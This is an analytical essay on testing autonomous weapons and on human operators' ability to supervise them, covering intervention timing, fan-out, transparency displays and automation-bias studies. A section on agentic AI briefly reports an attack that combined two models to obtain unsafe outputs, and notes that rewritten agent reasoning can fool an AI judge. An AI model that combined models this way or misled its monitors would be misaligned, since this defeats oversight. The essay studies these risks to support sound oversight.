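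In a working paper for the United Nations talks, the ICRC (2019) observed that civilian standards for industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars already set stringent requirements for predictability, reliability, operating limits, and deactivation or fail-safe behaviour. For autonomous weapons, the ICRC now asks for timely deactivation or, where necessary, for the weapon to destroy or neutralise itself.

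Testers should cut the link between the robot and its operator at every stage of an attack: during the search, while a proposal is awaiting an answer, after approval and in the middle of a burst of fire. The third case is easy to overlook, and it raises the question of whether an approval still counts when the link returns after failing for four minutes. Testers should also make several systems fail at once, since an enemy who jams the radio is likely to jam satellite navigation as well.

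A false navigation signal is more dangerous than a missing one, because a robot can detect a missing signal and stop. If the signal is false, the robot may calculate that it is inside the permitted area when it is a kilometre away, and the limit on the area then gives no protection.

### Stability after updates and learning

Test results apply only to the version of the software that was tested. If the makers retrain it to stop mistaking tripods for weapons, it may start mistaking crutches for weapons. An operator who has learnt to be careful about tripods will then be watching for the wrong error. If the robot keeps learning during a mission, nobody will have tested the version it is using when it fires. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) cites an American study that judged conventional testing "inadequate for testing software that learns and adapts".

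The simplest solution is to stop the robot from learning in the field, number each version and repeat the relevant tests after every change. Running 2,995 trials for each update is laborious, so the makers may argue that they changed only one function and that the other results still hold. This argument is reasonable for a new radio driver but weak for a retrained image classifier, because retraining may change its response to any picture.

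### Must the weapon itself be predictable?

Wood argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that no weapon is simply reliable or unreliable, in reply to critics who often say that autonomous weapons are too unreliable to be lawful. A rifle jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, but less often if the marine using it keeps the sand out. We should therefore judge a weapon's reliability for a particular task, place and user. A weapon must be predictable to be reliable, but its predictability also depends on the user, just as a dog's owner can predict its behaviour better than a stranger can.

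Wood's later article, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026), applies this to the law. On his reading, the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants mainly regulates how people use weapons. An anti-tank weapon that sometimes mistakes construction or farm machinery for a tank may still be lawful to use near farms if destroying the tanks is important enough, no available weapon would be more discriminating, and the risk to civilians is not excessive. For tasks such as recognising a uniform, he asks for performance comparable to a human combatant's in a similar situation. A pilot can't see who is wounded on the ground, so the legal standard is lower for the pilot than for a soldier in the trench. By the same reasoning, it should be high for a ground robot with a camera a few metres away.

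The ICRC wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons. According to its *Autonomous weapons*, it recommended in 2021 that states expressly rule them out, notably because of their indiscriminate effects. The law already prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. The ICRC regards using a weapon as equivalent to firing blind if the way it works prevents people from understanding, predicting or explaining what it will do. It is thinking particularly of weapons that keep learning after activation, and of complex swarms, whose collective behaviour people can describe only as probabilities.

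Wood and the ICRC disagree less than they seem to, since Wood accepts that nobody can rely on a weapon whose behaviour they can't foresee. They differ over opaque weapons that have behaved well in tests. In one place, the ICRC would prohibit weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict *and* explain. Read strictly, this includes weapons whose effects people can predict but not explain. That seems too strict, because a commander mainly needs to know what the weapon will do. However, trials only show how the weapon behaves in situations like those of the trials. To judge whether a new situation is similar enough, someone needs at least a rough idea of why the weapon behaves as it does. So an opaque weapon may be acceptable in a narrow and stable range of conditions, such as open sea, but is much harder to justify in a town.

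The ICRC's argument is strongest for weapons that keep learning, because no earlier test applies to them. It is weaker for swarms, since artillery officers also know only the probability of where their shells will land. If swarms differ from artillery, it has to be because shells scatter in much the same way in war as on the test range, while a swarm's behaviour may change.

Wood's position implies that armies have more to test, though he doesn't dwell on this. If reliability depends on the user, a test by the manufacturer's experts shows little about how the robot will perform with a tired conscript. Holding robots to a human standard also needs care, because all copies of a robot will make the same mistake, possibly on the same day, while soldiers' mistakes vary. As for surrender, Wood thinks machines can reliably recognise someone who lays down their arms and raises their hands. His example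 is a South Korean sentry gun that reportedly can, but evidence of its reliability would have to include how often it fails.

A commander who wants to spare civilians needs a weapon that behaves predictably, although predictability won't stop a commander who wants to attack them. *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) argues, however, that focusing on predictability is unlikely to reduce awful outcomes. It does accept that autonomous weapons can be highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviours.

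### AI agents and the assurance case

Engineers organise all this evidence in an assurance case, which consists of a claim about the system, the evidence for the claim, and an argument that links the two. For the ground robot, the claim might be that on evacuated roads in daylight it proposes attacks on fewer than 1% of the unarmed people it meets. The evidence is 299 trials without a failure. The argument is that the roads, light, people and software in the trials were sufficiently like those of the mission. Rain, enemies and software updates don't change the trial results, but they undermine the argument by making the mission less like the trials.

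*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines how well such arguments hold for AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps, choose their own sources and tools, and remember what they did before. These agents don't drive robots, but they advise the headquarters that decide where robots go. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a network of agents that will search intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders.

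The team extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO ones. They then identified eight assumptions about the system under test that these practices rely on, and the properties of AI agents weaken all eight.

| What testers assume | What an AI agent does |
|---|---|
| They can divide the possible behaviour into classes and sample each class | It devises new actions, and two that look alike may differ greatly in effect |
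| They know the inputs in advance | It chooses its sources as it works |
| The connected tools and platforms stay the same | It may gain new ones after certification |
| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Each step influences the next, and memory carries over |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Its memory changes its behaviour while the version number stays the same |
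| The objective stays fixed | It reorders its priorities as the situation changes |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents pass each other messages that nobody specified beforehand |
| A person can supervise the system | It is hard to understand, keeps changing and leaves less time to intervene |

One of their imagined cases shows the problem with the first assumption. An agent proposes moving a maintenance unit and a unit that is protecting the main attack, which starts in an hour. A tester who classes both proposals as "moves a unit" and samples only one may never look at the dangerous one.

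The figure of 299 depends on the fourth assumption. If an agent remembers its earlier trials, the trials are no longer independent, and the true uncertainty is greater than the formula indicates. The fifth assumption is a problem at sea. An agent that maintains a picture of the surrounding ships from one watch to the next also passes on its own guesses, which the new officer can't tell from observations. The agent no longer behaves as it did in the tests, but since nobody has changed the software, nothing prompts a new test.

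The seventh assumption can fail. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which two models each complied with harmful requests less than 3% of the time, but an attacker who combined them obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time.

They conclude that the public record doesn't support broad claims about how such a system will behave. They propose ten narrower ones instead, and think that testers could support some of these if the methods mature:

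- the agent is trustworthy in one defined role and context;
- testers can recognise an unsafe plan even when the final answer looks acceptable;
- software checks the most consequential actions against explicit rules before they happen;
- the variation from one run to the next stays within a stated range, so that testers can tell a real change from noise.

The remaining claims concern finding the cause of a change, correcting what the agent remembers, and tracing how errors spread between agents. Many of the methods are new, and nobody has validated them in military use. For example, some testers use another AI model to judge whether an agent acted properly, but rewriting the agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions can raise such a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%.

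Some of the evidence can only come from actual use. One proposal is to keep a frozen copy of the certified system and run it on a sample of the real inputs to see how far the system in use has drifted from it. Officials would then have to keep renewing their approval. Under the proposal, the evidence would also have an expiry date, and a named authority would be responsible for any remaining uncertainty.

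The team reviewed documents and conducted about a dozen interviews, but ran no tests of its own. Secret programmes may already have solved some of these problems. The team also didn't assess the eighth assumption, that a person can supervise the system. Testing it requires experiments with people, which the documents didn't cover, and a stable record of the system's performance for judging how far operators should rely on it. Until criteria for supervision exist, the team writes, the promise of human oversight is based on an operator being present, not on evidence that anyone is exercising oversight.

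## What must an operator be able to see, understand and do in time?

Supervising a robot takes time. To stop a mistake, the operator has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and give a command, and then the robot has to respond. The intervention window is the time between the moment an operator could notice the problem and the moment when nobody can stop the effect any more. If the sequence takes longer than the window, the operator can only watch. So anyone who claims that an operator controls a robot by intervening has to show that

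link delay + noticing + understanding + deciding + commanding and response ≤ intervention window

### A working button that gives no control

Suppose the makers set the armed ground robot to show the operator each target it picks and to fire twelve seconds later unless the operator aborts. It picks a surveyor carrying a tripod. The times below are invented but plausible for an operator who is also watching a map and listening to a radio.

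| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| The picture reaches the operator's screen | 1 s |
| The operator notices that the robot has picked a target | 3 s |
| The operator understands that the "weapon" is a tripod | 4 s |
| The operator decides to stop the attack | 3 s |
| The operator presses abort, the signal travels back and the gun becomes safe | 2 s |
| Total | 13 s |

A working abort button gives the operator no control if the robot fires one second before the abort takes effect. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, discuss a similar case, in which a driverless car suddenly hands control to its driver in difficult traffic. In their view, the driver was never in control, because the design left too little time to understand the situation and intervene.

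The makers could shorten the sequence or lengthen the window:

| Change | Sequence | Window | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 s | 12 s | −1 s |
| An alarm cuts noticing to 1 s | 11 s | 12 s | 1 s |
| A wider, sharper picture cuts understanding to 2 s | 11 s | 12 s | 1 s |
| A standing order to abort when in doubt cuts deciding to 1 s | 11 s | 12 s | 1 s |
| All three of these | 7 s | 12 s | 5 s |
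| The robot waits 20 s before firing | 13 s | 20 s | 7 s |

Designers could also remove the deadline by making the robot hold its fire until the operator approves. A slow response would then no longer cause a death, though a hurried operator may still approve without looking properly.

Even with one second to spare on average, the operator can often be too late, because the times vary. If the sequence takes 11 seconds on average, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 2 seconds, the operator will miss a 12-second window in about 31% of cases. To be in time in 95% of cases, the operator needs a window of at least 11 + 1.645 × 2, or about 14.3 seconds. Testers therefore have to time the whole sequence repeatedly, with different operators, and report how often it fits the window, not just the average time for each step.

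Telling operators to hurry can also make them less accurate. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* describes a civilian experiment in which participants were right in 90.4% of cases under low time pressure and 83.7% under high time pressure, mainly because they missed more dangerous items. An operator who saves two seconds by deciding faster may similarly stop fewer of the robot's mistakes, so testers should measure speed and accuracy in the same trials.

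Emily Defina, a legal adviser to the ICRC, suggests in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that armed forces may need to design and use autonomous systems at human speed. This is the 20-second option in the table. Armies can object that an enemy who really is armed could fire during those 20 seconds. Van Diggelen and colleagues write that armed forces want autonomy because the radio link may be too poor for remote control, events may be too fast, or there may be too many robots for the available operators. Each of these also makes it harder to intervene, so armies often most want autonomous robots in the situations where operators are least able to stop them.

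Van Diggelen and colleagues want people to settle as much as possible beforehand. They call this prior control and distinguish it from real-time control, which a person exercises as the moral problem arises. A commander who forbids in advance any attack on people near a building site uses up none of the twelve seconds. The commander also has time to think, but knows less about the situation than the operator who sees the surveyor, which is why they want last-minute adjustments made in real time.

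Defina takes the stricter view that human input in earlier phases can't substitute for the user's control during a specific attack. If this means that someone must be able to stop each shot, it seems too strict for a gun that shoots down missiles over an empty sea, because the crew can foresee nearly everything that matters when they switch it on. The view seems right for a robot in a street, because no commander can list in advance every harmless object that the software might mistake for a weapon.

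### How many robots can one person supervise?

The calculation so far was for an operator watching one robot. Armies would like one person to supervise several, and researchers in human-robot interaction estimate how many are possible with a simple formula called fan-out. It uses neglect time, which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator must then spend on it before it can work alone again.

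Fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 60/15 + 1, or five robots. While one robot works alone for a minute, the operator has time to attend to four others for 15 seconds each. If each robot needs 30 seconds of attention, the fan-out falls to 60/30 + 1, or three.

These figures are upper limits, because the formula assumes that the robots need attention one after another. In practice two will need it at once, and one has to wait. The operator also loses track of a robot while attending to the others and must work out again where it is and what it was doing. Adding the lost time to the interaction time corrects for both. If a robot that needs 15 seconds of attention typically loses another 15 in this way, the fan-out is 60/(15 + 15) + 1, or three robots instead of five. Beyond this point,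 adding robots may make the team perform worse. *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency* (2023) warns that more machines per person can overload the operator and lead to errors in taking in information and making decisions.

Fan-out measures how busy the operator is, which matters for robots that stop and wait when they need help, but it doesn't show whether the operator can stop an attack in time. At a fan-out of five, the operator is always busy with some robot. If another one picks a wrong target at a random moment, the operator takes 7.5 seconds on average to finish the current task before looking at it. This delay lengthens the improved sequence from 11 seconds to 18.5, but the window for stopping the attack is still 12 seconds. An operator might therefore supervise five robots that are driving, but only one that is about to fire. The makers could enforce this by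 letting only one robot at a time have an attack pending.

The operator may also have other work. *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots* (Young and Kott, 2016) describes a hypothetical infantry platoon that clears a building and moves on, leaving three to five small robots and some fixed sensors to guard it. The soldier in charge of the robots has to keep fighting alongside the platoon and can give the robots only limited attention. This soldier's interaction time includes the time needed to find cover and get out a screen.

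Changing how the soldier gives orders can reduce interaction time. In what Young and Kott call sequencing, the soldier gives each robot its task in turn and adjusts the timing as needed. With a playbook, the soldier picks a prepared plan, or play, for the whole group, such as guarding a building, and fills in a few details. The US Air Force's IMPACT system uses such plays. According to *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, its operator can change any part of a play at any time, and the software then reassigns the vehicles.

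A play saves time because the software fills in what the soldier leaves out. To stay in control, the soldier must be able to foresee what it will fill in. Young and Kott also point out that people and robots describe the world differently. A soldier may want the robots to watch "a shed in the back", but the robots' map may not contain anything labelled as a shed, especially if the map is unfinished. The interface has to show how the robots have interpreted the order before they act on it.

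### What the display must convey

An operator must understand what the robot is doing and why, as well as act in time, because someone pressing abort at random could also meet the time limit. Researchers use the term "agent transparency" for how well a machine makes this understanding possible.

The best-known model of agent transparency comes from Chen, Boyce and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. It builds on a theory of situation awareness by Mica Endsley, in which people first perceive the elements of a situation, then understand what they mean together, and then project what will happen next. The model asks the machine to support each of these stages. For the ground robot about to attack the surveyor, the display might convey:

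- what the robot is doing: it has stopped at the corner, is aiming at one person 80 metres away and will fire in twelve seconds;
- why: it has matched a long, thin object in the person's hands to a rifle;
- what it expects, and how uncertain this is: the shots will hit that person, but the light is poor and the robot can't see behind the parked van.

The second item might save the surveyor, because the operator can check "long, thin object" against the picture. The third might save someone behind the van.

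Operators also need some background knowledge that the display can't usefully convey in twelve seconds, but they can acquire it before the mission. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science organisation, describes Joseph Lyons's example of a robot that locates emergencies by combining satellite pictures with readings from ground sensors. An operator who knows how the robot does this will be suspicious of its reports if someone has tampered with the ground sensors.

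Armies already check people's understanding this way. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, describe how, before an operation, American subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent, then explain in detail how they will carry it out, so that the commander can correct misunderstandings. A robot could similarly present its planned route, target types and rules for holding fire, so that its operator could correct them while there was still plenty of time.

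### Do such displays help?

The best-known experiment, reported in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado et al., 2016), had participants direct a mixed group of simulated uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered a second choice. Every participant used three versions of the display, with eight missions for each. In three of every eight missions, the agent's recommendation was wrong because it didn't account for something, such as new intelligence or what the commander wanted.

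The simplest display showed only the plans. The next one added the agent's reasons, such as the speed and capabilities of the vehicles. The fullest display also included uncertainties, such as not knowing how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. Bhaskara reports how often participants accepted the recommendation when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. (The first row follows from the differences she gives, and the last column is calculated from the five right and three wrong recommendations.)

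| The display showed | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainties | 89% | 81% | 86% |

The reasons helped participants whether the advice was right or wrong. The uncertainties made no significant difference when the advice was right but helped considerably when it was wrong, the case that matters most for someone supervising a weapon. Earlier research had found that transparency increased operators' workload and response time, but Mercado and colleagues found no increase in either.

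Even with the fullest display, participants followed wrong advice in about one case in five. Their task was also easier than a real mission would be, because the information the agent displayed was always accurate. Its advice was wrong only when it hadn't taken account of something participants could learn elsewhere. But the ground robot's mistake is in its perception. If it has classified the tripod as a rifle, it may display "rifle" as its reason, and a clear explanation based on that error could make the operator more confident in the classification. So the operator also needs to see the evidence itself, in an image clear enough to show that the label is wrong. *Transparency in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2021) adds that the simulated vehicles lacked important physical properties of real robots, which creates a "reality gap" between such results and results with physical machines.

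Giving an operator more information doesn't always help. In one of the five studies that Bhaskara reviewed, participants guided a convoy through a simulated town while an agent suggested changes of route. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog ahead, but this benefit disappeared when it also said how old that information was. In another study, showing predicted outcomes improved participants' awareness of the situation, but adding uncertainties didn't. Bhaskara concluded that too much information may overwhelm the operator, and that nobody had established how much to show or what kind.

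Later experiments had many more missions. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students each completed 200 missions, half with a sparse display and half with a full one. The software's advice was right 75% of the time. With the full display, participants used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported a lower workload. They had more to read, but the full display showed how the software had calculated its advice and how conditions would affect each vehicle, so they presumably had less to work out for themselves.

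About half of the participants also saw whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. This had no overall benefit. When the software was only somewhat confident, they rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice. The label changed how willing they were to agree, but didn't make them better at telling right advice from wrong. Mercado's participants had learnt specifically what was uncertain. That may be more useful because people then know what to check, but the two tasks also differed in other ways, so this is only a guess.

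Some of these results are worrying for weapons. Tatasciore and colleagues mention two earlier experiments in which greater transparency biased people towards agreeing with the software. People became better at telling right advice from wrong, but mostly because they accepted more right advice, and less because they rejected more wrong advice. In a third experiment, by other researchers, greater transparency led people to reject wrong advice less often. An overall accuracy score could hide this. If a new display makes operators approve more lawful attacks but no better at stopping unlawful ones, it helps the army without better protecting the people at risk of unlawful attack. Testers should therefore report separately how often operators approve lawful attacks and how often they stop unlawful ones, and set a minimum for the latter.

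Two obvious remedies have also disappointed. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, found that letting operators choose how much to see made them no more accurate than a fixed setting did. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested withholding the recommendation so that operators would think for themselves. They found signs that operators then examined the additional information more closely, but that information improved their decisions only when a recommendation came with it, and operators were more accurate overall with a recommendation. This advantage probably depends on how good the recommendations are, so it may not hold for a robot that is often wrong in a crowded street.

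Most of these participants were students choosing vehicles on a screen, with no lives at stake and nobody trying to deceive them. In 2017 Bhaskara noted that researchers still had to find out whether time pressure or extra work would reduce the benefits of transparency. This question is crucial for the ground robot, because its operator has only four of the thirteen seconds to understand the picture, the reason and the uncertainty.

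### Designing the team

Van Diggelen and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, offer a method for deciding, before anyone builds the robot, what people must see and do. They treat control as a property of the whole team, including its people, machines and circumstances. Designers repeat a cycle of analysis, design and evaluation.

In the analysis, the team asks what the technology can do, who makes which decisions, and what those people know and how much time they have when they decide. The team also writes scenarios in which things go wrong. It then looks for moments when values conflict, as when a robot could search a house for terrorists at the expense of the residents' privacy. People have to make these decisions because the team's definition of meaningful human control requires them to make all moral decisions, meaning decisions that affect human values. A machine may still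 carry out a decision that a person has already made.

Taken literally, the definition is very demanding because it excludes any autonomous behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision. Even a robot's choice of which picture to show an operator influences what the operator decides. The team admits that the boundary is unclear. A guided torpedo plausibly just carries out its crew's decision, but it is harder to say this of an uncrewed vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat.

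For the design, the team suggests restricting autonomy to certain circumstances, and also a set of "team design patterns", which are reusable ways of dividing work between people and machines. Their example is a surveillance drone that unexpectedly finds civilians below it. Someone must weigh a thorough search against the civilians' privacy, and the patterns differ in when and how a person does this:

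- A person watches the drone's work and takes over on seeing civilians. This works only if the person notices them.
- The drone detects the civilians and calls the person. This saves time, but if the drone misses them, nobody may take over.
- Before the flight, a person forbids the drone to fly low over civilians. Nobody has to react in time, but nobody weighs this particular case either.
- A person sets rules beforehand and also makes the final decision at the last moment, as far as time allows.

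In a street, the armed robot would need the last of these, and the operator would need enough time to make the final decision. The team stresses that a pattern doesn't guarantee control. For example, whoever takes over must be available and already understand the situation.

The method's third part, evaluation, has three measures. Designers ask the people in the team whether they felt in control, check whether they had the expertise, time and awareness to decide well, and ask them afterwards whether they find the team's decisions ethically appropriate. These measures can give different results. For example, an operator who has never had a real need for the abort button may feel fully in control of the robot with the twelve-second window, even if that window is too short to decide well.

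The team tried the method on an unarmed, dog-shaped robot with cameras, heat sensors, microphones and speakers, and assumed it had abilities they expected robots to have about eight years later. In their scenario, an explosion has hit a block of flats in a fictional country. One group of three soldiers and five robots searches for victims, while another of the same size covertly looks for the perpetrators and tries to prevent a second attack. The robots work both in and out of the soldiers' sight, search a house semi-autonomously, help decide which victims need treatment first, and at one point lose their network connection.

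Eight soldiers walked through this scenario on a treadmill in virtual reality. A week later they returned for a workshop on the values that matter in such a mission. Their comments led to several requirements for the next version:

- The team must limit how much the soldiers and robots have to communicate, because some soldiers considered control important but didn't want to approve many of a robot's activities.
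- Soldiers must know where each robot is and what it is doing. They felt less in control when a robot was out of sight.
- A robot must stay with people. It can't arrest anyone, and an enemy who sees it will expect soldiers to follow.
- Commanders shouldn't use the robot on missions that require silence, unless its makers can make it quiet.
- The robot must be able to adapt the timing and execution of prepared instructions, since missions seldom go to plan.

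The soldiers also noticed that a camera 70 centimetres above the ground may miss victims whom a standing person would see. They wanted people to remain responsible and the robots to play a supporting role. They expected trust in the robots to grow slowly and be easy to lose.

Engineers who had looked only at the machine could easily have missed most of these requirements, because they concern when to use the robot and how to work with it. But they come from eight people's impressions of an imagined robot, which can't show whether any design meets them. The first two requirements can also conflict, because a robot that keeps reporting its position and activities adds to the communication that soldiers wanted to limit. A map that shows this information continuously, without requiring a reply, might satisfy both. Designers would then have to measure how long soldiers take to notice on the map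 that a robot has entered the wrong house.

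## How much do operators differ in skill, attention and trust?

Operator variation includes both differences between operators and changes in one operator over time. Two soldiers watching the same map will notice at different moments that a robot has entered the wrong house, and both will notice it more slowly at four in the morning than at noon.

An average doesn't show how much operators differ from one another or how much each operator's performance varies over time. Testers might find that operators of the armed ground robot stop 80% of its wrong proposals on average. Half of the operators could be stopping 95% and the other half 65%, in which case the surveyor's chance of survival depends on who is on duty. Or every operator could be stopping 95% when rested and 65% late in a long shift, in which case it depends on how long the operator has been working.

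Luck alone can produce the same figures. If twenty operators each have an 80% chance of stopping any wrong proposal, and each sees twenty wrong proposals, the best will typically stop 19 (95%) and the worst 13 (65%). To tell real differences from luck, testers have to show each operator many wrong proposals, on several days. The main experiments on trust gave each person ten or twelve trials in total, so their results can be used to compare groups but not to identify which soldiers are a risk.

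### Skill and attention

Jessie Chen and Michael Barnes of the US Army Research Laboratory have studied what makes some people better than others at supervising several robots. In *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control*, Chen, Barnes and Kenny (2011) had participants manage four simulated ground robots while also looking for targets, handling communications and monitoring gauges. A software agent called RoboLeader coordinated the robots and recommended new routes when the situation changed. The researchers set its reliability at 60% or 90% and made it prone to either false alarms or misses.

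For the armed ground robot, a false alarm is a proposal to attack someone unarmed, and a miss is a failure to report someone who is armed. The operator has to check every warning if the robot often raises false alarms, and has to keep searching the scene if it often misses people, because someone armed may be there even without a warning. Chen and colleagues found that the type of error affected the tasks that involved visual scanning: spotting targets, editing routes and keeping track of the situation. The presence of friendly soldiers also affected several measures of performance.

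Participants with higher spatial ability, the ability to picture where things are and how they move, did better at spotting targets and editing routes. Attentional control, the ability to focus and shift attention at will, affected how well people handled all the tasks together, especially communications and the gauges. In a later review, Chen and Barnes write that experience with video games may also affect how well people work with robots.

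Testers can easily miss differences in attentional control. If they score only how well operators manage the robots, two operators may look equally good even though one has stopped listening to the radio, which might be how the operator learns that civilians have come back to the street. The experimenters measured these abilities but didn't change them, so the results don't show that a course in spatial reasoning would make anyone a better operator.

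Operators also differ in how many machines they can manage. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army, cites an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain in which people redirected missiles in flight while messages interrupted them. Their performance began to decline beyond 16 missiles, close to the 17 aircraft that air traffic controllers could handle well in other studies. Researchers studying uncrewed aircraft have found lower limits, partly because the number depends on how much operators must do by hand.

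In swarm exercises run by DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, one person has supervised a hundred or more robots. This is possible only when the operator gives orders, such as plays, to whole groups of robots, and it doesn't show that most soldiers could do the same. A limit of 16 or 100 comes from a particular group or person, and a weaker operator will reach their own limit sooner, perhaps without noticing.

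### How knowledge of AI affects trust

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information shows it is wrong. The opposite error is disuse, or ignoring a machine whose advice is better than one's own judgement, which psychologists often call algorithm aversion. Both errors weaken control. An operator with automation bias approves the attack on the surveyor, and one prone to disuse may ignore a correct warning that the man in the picture is a civilian.

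For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked roughly 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to decide whether aeroplanes belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice attempts with feedback, participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aeroplanes whose features were partly or completely hidden. After most answers, they received advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could switch to the other answer.

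After advice from the AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% probability of switching from their first answer. The probability was 25% for people with a moderate amount and 16% for people with the most. Because the advice was random, it contradicted the first answer only half the time, so the rates of switching after a disagreement were probably about twice as high.

Horowitz and Kahn explain the curve as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. If they are right, an army that gives its operators an afternoon of training on how AI works could make them more likely to trust it too much. The survey can't establish this, because it compared different people and didn't teach anyone about AI. The far end of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 participants correctly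 answered both questions in a short quiz on AI.

Skill at the task mattered about as much. People who got every practice aeroplane wrong switched their answer more than 25% of the time after advice from the AI, while those with a perfect score switched 18% of the time. The advice was right as often as it was wrong, so switching wasn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who rarely switches may have good reason to be confident, or may just be stubborn.

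Differences of this size are too small to be useful for choosing operators. A statistical model that included people's AI background, age, education and practice scores had a pseudo-R² of 0.007, on a scale where 0 means the model predicts no better than the average and 1 means it predicts every case with certainty. The model didn't include whether the advice contradicted the person's first answer, which partly explains the poor fit. Even so, knowing all these facts about a soldier would hardly help an officer predict how that soldier would respond to the next piece of advice.

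### When the robot disagrees

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a more alarming experiment. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight aerial photographs in succession, for 650 milliseconds each, and each photograph carried a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. To make them take the task seriously, the experimenters had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction left by a drone strike.

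| | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 American adults online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions about killing reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. In the laboratory, it made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen. Online, people reversed their answers in 67.9% of cases when a humanoid robot spoke to them and in 65.1% when a plain machine disagreed through a text box. Makers therefore can't expect a less friendly interface on the ground robot to solve the problem.

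People who reversed their answers had initially been about 50% confident, compared with about 66% for those who kept them. People who thought the robot was more intelligent reversed their answers more often. The odds of a reversal were about 1.6 times as high when people had first identified enemies as when they had first identified civilians, which suggests that it is somewhat easier to talk people out of killing than into it.

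Were these people wrong to follow the robot? Once the symbol had disappeared, they had only their memory to go on. Suppose a person is right with probability a and a robot with probability b, and their errors are independent. If they disagree on a question with two possible answers, exactly one of them is right, and the probability that it is the robot is

b(1 − a) / [b(1 − a) + a(1 − b)]

This is more than one half whenever b is greater than a. A person who is right 72% of the time should defer to a robot that is right 90% of the time, because the robot will be right 78% of the time when they disagree. If the robot is only guessing, it will be right in 28% of their disagreements, and the person should keep their answer.

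So the participants' policy was reasonable, but they were badly mistaken about b. In the online experiment, they rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 on average and their own at 2.9. They might have noticed the mistake from how often they and the robot disagreed, since on the same assumptions two judges disagree half the time only if at least one is guessing. Holbrook and colleagues had thought people might infer that the robot was faulty, but many participants apparently blamed themselves, which is understandable after only twelve trials without being told who was right.

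By the strict definition, this was only partly automation bias, because participants had little other information with which to check the robot. They were in a similar position to an operator who glimpses a blurred figure and then has to rely on the robot's label. Holbrook and colleagues point out that their task doesn't resemble real military procedures for identifying threats, and they call for studies with people who have relevant expertise. The 58% and 67% therefore can't serve as estimates for soldiers. For soldiers too, though, recording one's own answer first, warnings that the robot is fallible and high stakes don't together guarantee independent judgement.

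### Are future officers different?

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) suggests that the public performs differently from the relatively junior personnel who would identify aircraft in practice, a difference Horowitz and Kahn had seen no reason to expect. In May 2025, the researchers gave the aeroplane task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university.

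In the easier trials, participants could see enough of the aeroplane to check the AI's advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of these trials, compared with 9.0% for members of the public. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it, Kahn and colleagues estimated the probability of following wrong advice as 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

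The second pair of figures is about twice the first, probably less because of the adjustment than because the two pairs cover different trials. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier trials, and the adviser was an AI in four of the nine experimental conditions, so about 524 easier trials (236 × 5 × 4/9) should have had advice from an AI. The 3.9% is a share of 516 trials, so it seems to include nearly all of these, whether the AI was right or wrong. The adjusted figures cover only the trials in which the AI was wrong, about half as many, so they better show what happens when the AI makes a mistake.

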